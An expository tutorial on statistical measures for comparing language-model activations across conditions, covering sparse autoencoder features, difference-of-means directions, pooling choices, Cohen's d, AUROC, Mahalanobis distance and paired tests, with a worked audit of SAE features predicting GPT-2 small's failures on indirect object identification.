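# Statistical measures for comparing neural network representations across conditions

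## What is compared when a network is studied under two conditions?

Interpretability research studies the intermediate numbers a neural network computes between input and output. Much of it compares these numbers across different situations, called conditions. For example, a researcher might record them while a language model processes true statements and then false ones, one question in two phrasings, or the same text before and after fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data). The researcher then wants to know whether the recordings differ, by how much, and in what respect. The statistics used for this mostly come from older fields such as psychology and ecology, where a subject typically yields a few measurements. A language model yields thousands of numbers for every word, so the researcher must first choose which ones to compare, and that choice can change the answer.

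### Activation vectors and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a list of numbers called its embedding. The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer computes an update for each token from the lists at that token and the tokens before it, and adds the update to a running total that starts as the token's embedding. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The residual stream at a given token, after a given layer, is an activation vector, and the activation vectors for a whole set of inputs make up a representation.

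*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) studied a model with 48 layers and a residual stream 5,120 numbers wide. A 100-token prompt therefore produces 4,800 activation vectors, or about 25 million numbers.

Individual coordinates of these vectors usually mean little. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, would not change the model's behavior. A change in a single coordinate is therefore rarely an interesting finding, and most studies look at directions instead.

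Raw activation units are also not comparable across models. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) measured the variance of activations within one class of texts, averaged over dimensions. It was about 0.01 in a Llama model and 4,000 to 7,000 in a Gemma model. A shift of 3 units along a typical dimension would be 30 standard deviations in the Llama model and less than a twentieth of one in the Gemma model. Most measures in use therefore divide by some estimate of spread or length.

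### A number, a set or a cloud

The simplest thing to compare is a single number per input. One way to get it is to project each activation vector $h$ onto a chosen direction, a unit vector $w$ in activation space. The result, $w^\top h$, is how far $h$ extends along $w$.

The other common source of single numbers is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that researchers train on a model's activation vectors. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, give the standard recipe. An encoder multiplies the activation vector $x$ by learned weights, adds a learned offset and sets every negative result to zero. This produces a long list of feature activations $f_i(x)$, far longer than $x$ itself. A decoder then tries to rebuild $x$ as a weighted sum, in which each feature contributes its own learned vector $d_i$:

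$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training minimizes the squared error between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ plus a penalty on the total feature activation. The penalty favors explaining each vector with few features, and researchers hope that those few correspond to things a person can name. In Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found a feature that is active on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. Their dictionaries had from 1 million to 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 were active per token.

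The reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Up to 35% may therefore be missing, and a comparison of features cannot detect changes in the missing part.

SAEs also differ in how they determine which features are active. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) uses both of the common newer types: JumpReLU, which zeroes any activation below a threshold learned separately for each feature, and TopK, which keeps only the k largest activations. The number of active features per token is more or less fixed under TopK but varies under JumpReLU, so two conditions compared using JumpReLU can differ in how many features are active as well as in which ones. Few researchers now train their own SAEs for open models. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), for example, supplies ready-made ones for every layer of the Gemma 3 family.

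A researcher can compare the whole set of features active on an input instead of following one feature, ignoring how strongly each is active. These sets are small. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) used a dictionary of 16,384 features for Gemma-3-27B and found an average of 22 active per text at layer 31.

A comparison can also keep every neuron's response to every input. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) treats a representation as a matrix with one row per input and one column per neuron. Geometrically, this is a cloud of points, one for each input. Comparing two clouds requires using the same inputs for both and deciding what counts as "the same". If one cloud is a rotated copy of the other, the distances between inputs are equal in both even though the coordinates differ, and for many purposes a researcher would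 want to call the two identical.

### How a difference-of-means direction is computed

Directions have to come from somewhere. The most common recipe averages the activation vectors in each condition, subtracts one average from the other and scales the result to length one:

$$w = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\lVert \mu_1 - \mu_0 \rVert}$$

In a toy network with three-dimensional activations, two inputs in condition 1 give (4, 1, 5) and (2, 3, 3), with mean (3, 2, 4). Two inputs in condition 0 give (1, 2, 0) and (−1, 2, 0), with mean (0, 2, 0). The difference between the means is (3, 0, 4), which has length 5 and direction (0.6, 0, 0.8). Projecting the four activations onto this direction gives 6.4 and 3.6 for condition 1, and 0.6 and −0.6 for condition 0. The gap between the average projections of the two groups always equals the length of the difference vector, which is 5 here.

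This means that the direction between two group means can separate the groups even when both come from the same distribution. Suppose a researcher draws two groups of 50 vectors from a distribution with 5,120 independent coordinates, each with standard deviation 1. The two sample means will typically differ by about 0.2 in each coordinate, so the vector between them has length of about $0.2\sqrt{5120} \approx 14$. When the same 100 inputs are projected onto this vector, the groups are about 14 standard deviations apart, but new inputs would show no systematic gap. Real activations vary mostly along far fewer directions, which makes the artifact smaller but does not remove it. The remedy is to compute the direction from one part of the data and measure the gap on another, as Sadeghi and Becker do.

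According to *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), versions of the recipe differ mainly in the number of contrasting examples (sometimes a single pair), the layer and the token position. Many use pairs. For example, *Steering LLMs for Formal Theorem Proving* (2025) contrasts ordinary proof prompts with the same prompts plus some reasoning in plain language, so what the two versions share largely cancels in the subtraction. The average of the within-pair differences equals the difference of the averages, so for a given set of inputs the direction is the same whether or not the researcher keeps track of the pairs.

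The difference of means does not account for how widely the vectors scatter within each condition. Sadeghi and Becker found that directions corrected for this scatter are better for detecting a concept, while directions closer to the uncorrected difference are better for changing what the model does.

### Choices that come before the statistics

Every one of these objects depends on which activation vectors the researcher keeps, and studies disagree about that.

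Two studies of "the representation in Llama-3.1-8B" may examine layers that are far apart, even if each chose its layer for good reason. Sadeghi and Becker fixed theirs in advance at about 0.44 of each model's depth, which is layer 14 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They later checked it against nine other depths and found its AUROC (the chance that a random text with the concept scores above a random text without it) was within 0.004 of the best. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026), a benchmark of ways to summarize a text's activations, tried layers 16, 24 and 31 of the base version of that model and used 31, the last. Agarwal picked the layer that best separated the benchmark's 17 concepts on training data, using the simplest summary method to avoid favoring any of the methods being compared.

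Researchers also choose which tokens' activation vectors to compare. In most language models, each token's vector can depend only on that token and earlier ones, so only the last token's vector can reflect the entire text. The last token is therefore a popular choice, but *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) concentrates on the first five tokens, where traces of fine-tuning were readable even on unrelated web text.

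A researcher who wants one vector or number per text has to collapse the tokens somehow, which is known as pooling. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) describes the usual options:

- Last-token pooling keeps the final vector.
- Mean pooling averages over all tokens, which dilutes a signal that is present on only a few of them.
- Max pooling takes the largest value along each dimension or feature, which preserves a brief signal but is sensitive to outliers.

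The choice of pooling method can reverse a result. Suppose a feature has activations 0, 8, 0, 0 over the four tokens of text A and 2, 2, 2, 2 over those of text B. The feature's pooled activation is higher for A under max pooling (8 versus 2), higher for B under last-token pooling (2 versus 0), and equal under mean pooling (2 for both).

No pooling rule is best in every case. Sadeghi and Becker found that last-token reading was better than max pooling for both of their main concepts in all three models. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* reports that last-token pooling did better on an environmental classification task, while max pooling did better on a social and a governance one. In Agarwal's comparison of 19 pooling rules, the best had an average AUROC of 0.780 and the last token had 0.764. This gap is small compared with the 0.15 difference between two ways of constructing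 the direction, but the average includes concepts so easy that nearly any rule works. On concepts of medium difficulty, the gap was 0.04 to 0.11.

The choice of pooling method matters more when comparing sets of features. When Karne compared the features active on different texts, max pooling pushed the overlap close to 1.0, mean pooling gave erratic values from layer to layer, and only last-token pooling cleanly separated texts with the same meaning from unrelated ones. Max pooling probably raises the overlap because it counts a feature as active if it was active on any token, which makes the sets so large that they nearly coincide.

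Mean pooling also makes the measured difference depend on text length. If two texts differ only in their final token, all their earlier activation vectors are identical and cancel in the subtraction, so the mean-pooled difference is the last-token difference divided by the number of tokens. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) confirmed this on 5,030 pairs, where the mean-pooled and last-token differences had a cosine similarity of 0.99999 (1 means the same direction). Its prompts had a median length of under 20 tokens in one dataset and about 195 in another, so mean pooling would make the same last-token change look about ten times smaller in the second dataset.

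*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses max pooling partly to reduce the influence of text length. Some influence remains because a longer text gives a feature more tokens on which to peak, so matching the lengths of the texts is safer.

### Separate groups, matched pairs and two models

Ma and colleagues collected one set of texts with step-by-step reasoning and another without it, then compared each feature's activation across the two. This design uses separate groups, so no text in one condition is paired with a particular text in the other. It is easy to set up and can use existing text. Its drawback is that the groups also differ in everything that tends to accompany reasoning, including the frequent use of words such as "wait" and "but".

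Matched pairs are meant to remove such differences. Nadaf had the model write each response under neutral instructions, then ran that response through the model twice, once after instructions that described the speaker as reckless and once after instructions that described the same speaker as cautious. The response tokens were identical, so any difference in their activation vectors has to come from the instructions. Such tight control is not always possible. Of the 17 concepts in *PoolBench*, seven have matched negatives, made by rewriting a passage without the relevant markers and keeping its length within 25 tokens of the original. For the other ten, Agarwal used unrelated passages from other sources.

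A researcher can also hold the inputs fixed and change the network. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* runs 10,000 ordinary texts through a model before and after fine-tuning and subtracts one set of activation vectors from the other. This is a paired design too, since each text supplies one value from each model. The subtraction makes sense because the fine-tuned model started as a copy of the base model and mostly kept its coordinates. Two models trained independently do not share coordinates, and their vectors may differ in number of dimensions. To compare them, a researcher has to fit a map between them, as Sadeghi and Becker did, or use a measure that compares the sets of activations as wholes without matching their axes.

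### Chance, size and what counts as one observation

Any two finite samples differ a little. The null hypothesis is the assumption that the relationship under study is absent, for instance that a feature behaves identically in both conditions. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. People often misread it as the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

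An effect size measures how large a difference is, for example by dividing the gap between two group means by the spread within the groups. The p-value also depends on the number of inputs, so it can't be used to measure size. For a tiny gap of one tenth of a standard deviation, a standard test with 100 inputs per condition gives a p-value of about 0.48, which is not significant. With 10,000 inputs per condition, the same gap in the same network gives about $10^{-12}$. For this reason, Ma and colleagues use both measures when they test whether inserting a few words into ordinary text activates a feature. They call the feature token-driven only if the effect size is at least 0.8 and the p-value is below 0.01.

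Because the p-value depends so heavily on the number of observations, the choice of what counts as one observation, called the unit of analysis, matters. Nadaf's main comparisons include eight standard questions with 50 generated answers each, or 400 answers in total. Answers to the same question resemble each other, and if they were near copies, treating all 400 as independent would understate the uncertainty by a factor of about seven (the square root of 50). Nadaf therefore uses the prompt as the unit. The problem is worse with tokens, because neighboring tokens share most of their context and a single prompt can supply hundreds of them.

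The questions a researcher can put to such data call for different families of measures:

| Question | What goes in | Family of measures |
|---|---|---|
| How large is the difference? | One number per input, in each condition | Effect sizes, such as Cohen's d |
| Are the same features active? | Two sets of active features | Set overlap, such as the Jaccard index |
| Do two changes point the same way? | Two directions | Alignment, usually cosine similarity |
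| Do two representations have the same geometry? | Two clouds of activation vectors for the same inputs | Similarity measures for whole spaces |
| Could the result be chance? | Any of the above, with a stated unit of analysis | Significance tests and comparison with a null distribution (the values a measure takes when the relationship is absent) |

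## How large is the difference between two groups of inputs?

With one number per input, the obvious way to compare two conditions is to subtract one condition's mean from the other's. Most effect sizes then divide this difference by the spread of values within a condition, because activation scales differ even between features of the same SAE.

### Cohen's d

The most common version is d, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen:

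$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_0}{s_{\text{pooled}}}, \qquad s_{\text{pooled}} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum (x_1-\bar{x}_1)^2 + \sum (x_0-\bar{x}_0)^2}{n_1+n_0-2}}$$

$x_1$ and $x_0$ are the individual values in each condition, $\bar{x}$ is their mean and $n$ is the number of inputs. To calculate the pooled standard deviation, we square each value's distance from the mean of its own condition, add the squares over both conditions, divide by the total number of inputs minus two, and take the square root. We subtract two because we estimated two means from the data. Using each condition's own mean keeps the difference between the conditions out of the estimate of spread.

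Suppose a feature's activations are 4, 7 and 10 in condition 1 and 3, 4 and 5 in condition 0. The means are 7 and 4. The squared distances from each condition's mean add up to 18 in condition 1 and 2 in condition 0. Dividing their total of 20 by 4 degrees of freedom gives a pooled variance of 5, so the pooled standard deviation is 2.24. Cohen's d is 3/2.24 = 1.34, which means the two means are about 1.34 standard deviations apart.

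This value is too high on average, because a standard deviation estimated from a few inputs is sometimes much too small, and dividing by it then gives a huge d. Hedges' g corrects for this. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, gives the usual approximation:

$$g = d \times \left(1 - \frac{3}{4(n_1+n_0)-9}\right)$$

With six inputs the factor is 0.8, so g is 1.07. With 50 inputs per condition the factor is 0.992 and hardly matters, though Lakens recommends reporting g anyway because it takes no extra effort. Lakens also relates d to the ordinary two-sample t-test by $d = t\sqrt{1/n_1 + 1/n_0}$, so a reader can calculate d from any paper that reports t and the group sizes.

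An estimate of d also needs a standard error. Jung and Aloe (2025), in *Standardized Mean Differences*, give an approximate variance that in large samples comes to

$$\text{SE}(d) \approx \sqrt{\frac{n_1+n_0}{n_1 n_0} + \frac{d^2}{2(n_1+n_0)}}$$

For the six inputs above, the standard error of d is 0.90, so a rough 95% interval runs from −0.4 to 3.1. With 50 inputs per condition and a d of 0.5, the standard error is 0.20.

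The same formula gives the size of d to expect by chance. If the conditions do not differ, d averages zero, but its absolute value averages about 0.16 with 50 inputs per condition and about 0.36 with 10. A researcher who ranks features by the absolute value of d should compare those values with these chance averages rather than with zero.

### What d assumes

Pooling makes sense if the two conditions have similar spreads, but in the toy example the standard deviations are 3 and 1. Glass's delta uses only one of them, normally that of the comparison condition. According to *Standardized mean differences in meta‐analysis*, this is because a treatment may change the spread as well as the mean, and the change in spread should not affect the effect size. With condition 0 as the comparison, Glass's delta is 3/1 = 3.0. With condition 1 it is 3/3 = 1.0. Lakens advises reporting it whenever the standard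 deviations differ substantially. That works well when one condition is a natural baseline, such as a model before fine-tuning. Between true and false statements there is no obvious baseline, so it is better to report both values.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric standardized mean difference and its application to meta-analysis*, go further and call d "meaningless" when the variances differ, because the groups then have no common standard deviation to estimate. They propose dividing the difference in means by a geometric average of the two standard deviations, which gives 1.73 here.

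When the spreads are unequal, d also depends on how many inputs each condition has, because the larger group has more weight in the pooled standard deviation. *Meta-analysis of ratios of sample variances* (2014) illustrates this with two populations, one with mean 1.1 and standard deviation 0.12, the other with mean 1.0 and standard deviation 0.2. By the formula above, d is about 0.5 with 10 values from the first population and 190 from the second, and about 0.8 with 190 from the first and 10 from the second.

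The standard error also assumes independent inputs, so it is too small when a researcher counts repeated answers to the same question separately. Averaging the answers to each question first fixes this, but it can also raise d by removing variation among those answers from the denominator. Values of d computed from single answers are therefore not comparable with values computed from question averages. Matched pairs need a different denominator, the standard deviation of the within-pair differences, which gives d_z.

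### Small, medium and large

Researchers often call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Schäfer and Schwarz (2019), in *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research*, trace these labels to Cohen, who reasoned from examples such as the heights of women and men. For Cohen, a medium effect was "likely to be visible to the naked eye of a careful observer", a small effect was noticeably smaller but not trivial, and a large effect was as far above medium as small was below it. He never surveyed actual effects and admitted that he based the labels on intuition. *Denouncing the use of field-specific effect size distributions to inform magnitude* notes that he recommended them only when no better basis was available.

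These benchmarks fit psychology itself only loosely. Schäfer and Schwarz found a median correlation of 0.36 among 900 randomly drawn published effects and 0.16 among 93 effects from preregistered studies. With equal groups, those correspond to a d of roughly 0.77 and 0.32. *A tutorial for calculating field-specific effect size distributions* cites benchmarks of 0.15, 0.36 and 0.65 for social psychology.

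Interpretability papers still use these labels. Ma and colleagues describe average effect sizes of 0.675 to 1.043 among their top 100 features as medium to large. In *The Knowledge Microscope*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) cite d above 0.8 as confirming that SAE features separate related facts from unrelated ones. But two normal curves of equal spread whose means are 0.8 standard deviations apart share 69% of their area, so passing that threshold is weak evidence of a clean separation, although the actual values in that study may be well above it.

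There are two reasons to distrust the labels for activations in particular.

The first concerns the denominator of d, the standard deviation. In psychology, the spread comes from differences between people and from noisy measurement, and the researcher controls only part of it. A network that processes the same text twice computes the same activations, apart from rounding, so the spread comes almost entirely from the researcher's choice of texts. Three hundred prompts built from one template will usually vary much less than 300 passages of web text. Jung and Aloe show, in another setting, that a gap of 10 points gives a d of 5 if the standard deviation is 2 and a d of 10 if it is 1. Similarly, a narrower set of prompts can double d without changing the gap.

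The other reason is that researchers often derive the direction they measure along from the same difference they want to measure. Along a difference-of-means direction, d is inflated unless it is computed on inputs that weren't used to find the direction.

A better comparison is with the values of d for other features or directions in the same network on the same inputs. Another is with the values of d obtained by shuffling the condition labels many times and, after each shuffle, repeating every step that used the labels.

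### AUROC and Cliff's delta

AUROC compares individual values instead of using means and standard deviations. It is the share of all possible pairs, with one input from each condition, in which the condition 1 value is higher, counting ties as half. The toy example has nine such pairs. The condition 1 values 7 and 10 are both higher than 3, 4 and 5, which accounts for six pairs. The remaining condition 1 value, 4, is higher than 3, equal to 4 and lower than 5. The condition 1 value is therefore higher in seven pairs and tied in one, so AUROC is 7.5/9 = 0.83.

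Cliff's delta is the share of wins minus the share of losses, here (7 − 1)/9 = 0.67. It equals 2 × AUROC − 1, so it gives the same information on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no difference. The chance level of AUROC is 0.5. With 50 inputs per condition and no ties, the standard error of AUROC under the null hypothesis is about 0.06, so values between 0.39 and 0.61 are consistent with chance.

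Outliers have little influence on AUROC because it depends only on the order of the values. If the 10 in the toy example were 100, AUROC would stay at 0.83. The gap between the means would grow from 3 to 33, but d would fall from 1.34 to 0.85 because the standard deviation would grow by a larger factor than the gap.

For normal groups with equal spread, d and AUROC are interchangeable. The difference between a random value from each group has a mean of d standard deviations and a spread of √2 standard deviations, so

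$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal value falls below z. This gives:

| d | AUROC | Cliff's delta |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| 0.8 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

A "large" effect thus leaves more than a quarter of the pairs in the wrong order. The table also shows the main weakness of AUROC, which is that it saturates. It is already nearly 1 at a d of 4, so it can't be much higher at a d of 40. It can also be exactly 0.5 for two conditions that have the same center but very different spreads.

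The conversion from d to a probability fails for other shapes. Perugini, Calignano and Pastore (2026), in *Not normal*, simulated pairs of groups, some with strong skew or a fivefold difference in standard deviation. d recovered the standardized gap between the means with little bias, but the probability derived from d under the normal formula did much worse. The groups were always equal in size, so the simulations did not test how d depends on group sizes. A researcher who wants the probability should count the pairs directly.

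### Features that are mostly zero

The values of SAE features are far from normally distributed. Most features are inactive on most inputs, so their values are mostly exactly zero, with some positive numbers. The mean therefore combines how often a feature is active with how strongly it activates.

Suppose two groups are equally large, and a feature is active on 10% of inputs in condition 1, always at the same strength, and on none in condition 0. Its d is 0.47, which is nearly "medium", whatever the strength, because the strength cancels out of the fraction. 90% of the inputs in condition 1 have the same value as every input in condition 0, so the AUROC is only 0.55. Reading d as a shift between two bell curves would wrongly suggest that inputs in condition 1 generally score somewhat higher, with an AUROC of 0.63.

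The treatment of ties also matters, because two zeros are a tie. Ma and colleagues print a formula for AUROC that counts only strict wins, so a feature that is never active gets 0 instead of 0.5. In one of their comparisons, the selected features had an average d of 0.830 and an average AUROC of 0.667. Normal groups with equal spread and the same d would have an AUROC of about 0.72. Uncounted ties could explain some of the gap if their code followed the printed formula, but skewed values could too.

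It is often clearer to report how frequently the feature is active in each condition, and separately how strong it is when active. Ma and colleagues also rank features by a frequency ratio:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{f_1 + 0.01}{f_0 + 0.01}$$

where $f_1$ and $f_0$ are the shares of inputs on which the feature's activation exceeds a threshold. The chance baseline is about 1. The added 0.01 prevents division by zero and holds back rare features. A feature active on 40% and 20% of inputs gets a ratio of 1.95, while one active on 0.4% and 0.2% gets 1.17, although the raw ratio is 2 in both cases. Without the 0.01, a feature active on a single input in condition 1 and none in condition 0 would have an infinite ratio and go straight to the top of the list.

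### An audit of GPT-2 small

These measures can disagree, as in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026). The researchers looked for SAE features that distinguish failures from successes when GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter language model from 2019, performs indirect object identification. A typical prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right continuation is "Mary". A program generated 300 prompts from four templates, 29 names, eight places and eight objects. The model got 239 right and 61 wrong.

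Moghadasi and Ghaderi measured the activations of 24,576 features at the input to layer 8 and averaged them over the last three tokens of each prompt. They then computed d for every feature, with failures as condition 1. About 96% of the features had a d within ±0.2, and this spread is a more useful yardstick for this network than Cohen's labels. Only 105 features had an absolute d above 0.8, and 146 differed significantly after Holm correction, which adjusts for running many tests.

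Feature 17,491 ranked first, with d = +2.93. Its average activation was 10.28 on failures and 0.18 on successes. Neuronpedia, an online catalog of SAE features, labels it as relating to cryptographic keys.

If the values were normal with equal spreads, a d of 2.93 would mean an AUROC of 0.98, and the feature would separate failures from successes almost perfectly. But it was active on only 42 of the 61 failures and 3 of the 239 successes. Those counts nearly fix the AUROC. Of the 14,579 pairs of a failure and a success:

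- 9,912 pair an active failure with an inactive success, and count as wins.
- 4,484 are ties at zero, and count half.
- 126 have the feature active on both sides, and count as wins if the active failures score highest.
- 57 pair an inactive failure with an active success, and count as losses.

The result is 0.84, or 0.83 if the 126 undecided pairs are all counted the other way. Moghadasi and Ghaderi report 0.839 for a classifier using this feature alone. The feature is inactive on 19 of the failures, nearly a third, and does not help with those.

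The spreads were also far from equal. The reported d and t-statistic imply a standard deviation of about 6.9 among failures and 1.7 among successes. Glass's delta is therefore about 1.5 if we divide by the failures' standard deviation and 5.8 if we divide by the successes'. The pooled value is as high as 2.93 partly because the successes, which vary less, outnumber the failures four to one. If the model had failed on half the prompts, with the same distribution of activations in each group, d would have been about 2.0 and the AUROC would not have changed. The usual standard error for d, 0.19, is too small for the same reason. The uncertainty in the gap between the means alone gives a standard error of about 0.26.

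### What the top feature was tracking

The feature was active because of a single word, "keys". The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts whose object was "the keys" (93.3%) and on 19 of the 255 prompts with one of the other seven objects (7.5%). The feature was essentially inactive on those 255 prompts. The averaging window made such a result likely, because the last three tokens of a sentence ending "gave the keys to" include "keys".

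The counts of 42 and 3 are the same for the feature and for the word. A variable equal to 1 on the keys prompts and 0 elsewhere would have d = 2.91. The word "keys" therefore accounts for almost all of feature 17,491's effect size, and any feature that is active on that word at a fairly steady strength would score about as high. Many apparently did, since the top ten features had d between 2.66 and 2.93 even though their average activations on failures ranged from 0.48 to 10.28.

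Moghadasi and Ghaderi first interpreted the result to mean that the model takes "keys" in its cryptographic sense, which interferes with the task. They then tested this interpretation in three ways.

They first removed the feature by subtracting its contribution from the residual stream at every token of the 45 keys prompts, then had the model answer again. If the feature caused the failures, accuracy should have risen, but it fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, or from three correct answers to two. This rules out the simplest causal explanation, that this one feature at this one layer caused the failures. Other features with the same information may have caused them, or the problem may have arisen in an earlier layer. The first possibility is quite plausible, given how many features seem to track the word.

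The SAE made it possible to name the signal, but its features predicted failure only about as well as the raw activations did. A logistic regression, which learns a weighted sum of its inputs to predict failure, reached an AUROC of 0.929 on held-out prompts using the raw 768-number activation vectors, 0.927 using the top 100 SAE features, and 0.933 using all 24,576. The top five and top ten features (0.838 and 0.837) did no better than the top one alone (0.839), as one would expect if they all encode the same word.

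Finally, they generated new sets of 300 prompts, for five random seeds including the original. The model failed on 75.0% to 93.3% of the keys prompts each time, so that finding is solid. Feature 17,491 ranked first only in the original run. Feature 7,536 ranked first twice, and features 10,960 and 19,149 once each. The other three features had all been in the top five originally, with d between 2.78 and 2.90. When several features are near copies of one variable, small changes in the prompts decide which ranks first.

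Without the keys prompts, only five features were still significant. The largest d was about 1.40, and 31 features had an absolute d above 0.8. That count is hard to interpret because only 19 failures were left, against 236 successes. In groups of those sizes, a feature that is active on one failed prompt and on nothing else has a d of 0.86 however strongly it activates. This counts as a "large" effect, although the feature's AUROC is only 0.53.

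### Mahalanobis distance

Everything so far compares one number per input. The Mahalanobis distance extends d to whole activation vectors:

$$D = \sqrt{(\mu_1-\mu_0)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\mu_1-\mu_0)}$$

Here $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the mean vectors of the two conditions, and $\Sigma$ is the pooled covariance matrix, which measures how much each coordinate varies within a condition and how much each pair of coordinates varies together. Multiplying by its inverse serves the same purpose as dividing by the standard deviation in d. With a single coordinate, D is the absolute value of d.

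D depends strongly on the correlations between coordinates. Suppose two coordinates each differ between the conditions by one standard deviation and have a correlation of 0.8 within each condition. If both shift upward, D is 1.05, barely above the value of 1 for either coordinate alone, because the two usually rise and fall together. If one shifts up and the other down, D is 3.16, because that combination is rare within a condition.

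D is also the largest absolute d that any direction can produce. The direction that gives this value is $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1-\mu_0)$ scaled to length one, which is the difference of means corrected for scatter. D is therefore a useful measure of how well a linear readout could separate two conditions.

$\Sigma$ is hard to estimate because it has 295,296 distinct entries for activation vectors of 768 numbers. The 300 prompts of the GPT-2 audit can provide information about at most 298 directions, since each prompt adds one and estimating the two group means removes two. In the remaining 470 directions the estimated variance is exactly zero, so the matrix has no inverse and D does not exist. There will almost always be some direction along which all failures have one identical value and all successes another. This looks like perfect separation, but it would be just as likely to appear if the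 labels had been assigned at random.

D can be calculated when there are more inputs than dimensions, but the result may still be unreliable. If each condition has 1,000 inputs and all of them come from the same normal distribution in 768 dimensions, the true distance is zero, but the calculated D is about 1.6. In 5,120 dimensions, a common width for larger models, D could not be calculated from those 2,000 inputs.

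Researchers can get around this by adding a small constant to the diagonal of $\Sigma$, which makes it invertible and keeps directions with little data from dominating. They can also first reduce the vectors to a few dozen directions, chosen without looking at the condition labels. D is still biased upward with either method, so it is safest to fit the direction on some of the inputs and compute an ordinary d or AUROC along it on the rest. The raw-activation figure of 0.929 in the GPT-2 audit is informative because it comes from held-out prompts. On the prompts used for fitting, a linear classifier with 768 weights could have reached 1.0 with almost any labels.

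## How are matched pairs tested?

Prompts usually differ from each other much more than two phrasings of the same prompt do. A feature that tracks legal language, for instance, is strongly active on a contract and inactive on a recipe, however the researcher words the request. When the conditions are separate groups, this variation between prompts inflates the denominator of d and the standard error. If every prompt appears in both conditions, subtracting each prompt's value in one condition from its value in the other removes this variation.

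Here are made-up activations of one feature on eight prompts, each in two phrasings:

| Prompt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition A | 2.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 5.0 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| Condition B | 1.8 | 2.9 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 4.6 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| A − B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.7 | −0.1 |

The means are 2.90 and 2.51, a difference of 0.39. The pooled standard deviation is 1.25, so d is only 0.31, and an unpaired t-test gives p = 0.55. But A is higher in seven of the eight pairs, and the within-pair differences have a standard deviation of only 0.27.

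### Why pairing helps

The variance of the differences depends on how closely the two members of a pair move together:

$$s_{\text{diff}}^2 = s_A^2 + s_B^2 - 2\,r\,s_A s_B$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the standard deviations in the two conditions, and r is the correlation between the A values and the B values across prompts. If both conditions have the same standard deviation s, this becomes

$$s_{\text{diff}}^2 = 2s^2(1-r)$$

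If the two values in a pair are uncorrelated, their difference has twice the variance of a single value. At a correlation of r = 0.5 the two variances are equal, and at r = 0.99 the difference has 2% of the variance of a single value.

In the example, r is 0.984. The standard error of the gap is 0.63 if we ignore the pairing and 0.097 if we use it. To get the same precision from separate groups, a researcher would need about 330 prompts in each condition instead of eight pairs.

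A paired t-test on n pairs has n − 1 degrees of freedom, while an unpaired test has 2n − 2, so t must be slightly larger for the paired test to reach significance. This disadvantage only matters when r, the correlation between paired values, is close to zero or negative. Two phrasings of a prompt, or two checkpoints of a model run on the same text, normally give strongly correlated values. Ignoring the pairing then makes real differences harder to detect. The independent-samples test that Ma and colleagues applied to the same texts before and after editing has this drawback.

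### The paired effect size

The paired effect size is the mean difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences:

$$d_z = \frac{\bar{x}_A - \bar{x}_B}{s_{\text{diff}}} = \frac{0.3875}{0.275} = 1.41$$

*A case against default effect sizes in sport and exercise science* describes Cohen's d_z as a signal-to-noise ratio because it divides the average change by the standard deviation of the changes. It equals the paired t-statistic divided by √n, so readers can calculate it from any paper that reports t and the number of pairs. Unlike t, it does not tend to grow as a study adds pairs.

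When the spreads are equal, substituting the formula for $s_{\text{diff}}$ gives

$$d_z = \frac{d}{\sqrt{2(1-r)}}$$

The same d of 0.2 therefore corresponds to a d_z of 0.14 at r = 0, 0.20 at r = 0.5, 0.45 at r = 0.9 and 1.41 at r = 0.99.

At high correlations, this shortcut is sensitive to small differences between the standard deviations. For the eight pairs, it gives 1.72 instead of 1.41 because it assumes equal standard deviations, when they are actually 1.33 and 1.17. This small mismatch accounts for a third of the variance of the paired differences because the correlation has removed nearly all the other variance.

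A d_z is not comparable with a d, or with Cohen's labels, which refer to d. Yet papers often call d_z "Cohen's d" and apply the labels to it. *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases*, a neuroscience study, does so explicitly. Chen and colleagues seem to do the same when they compare SAE features with neurons. They report paired t-tests, and the ratio of t to "Cohen's d" is constant within each table apart from rounding, as it would be for d_z. In their table on how well activations separate different mixtures of facts, the ratio is about 22.3, which implies about 500 pairs.

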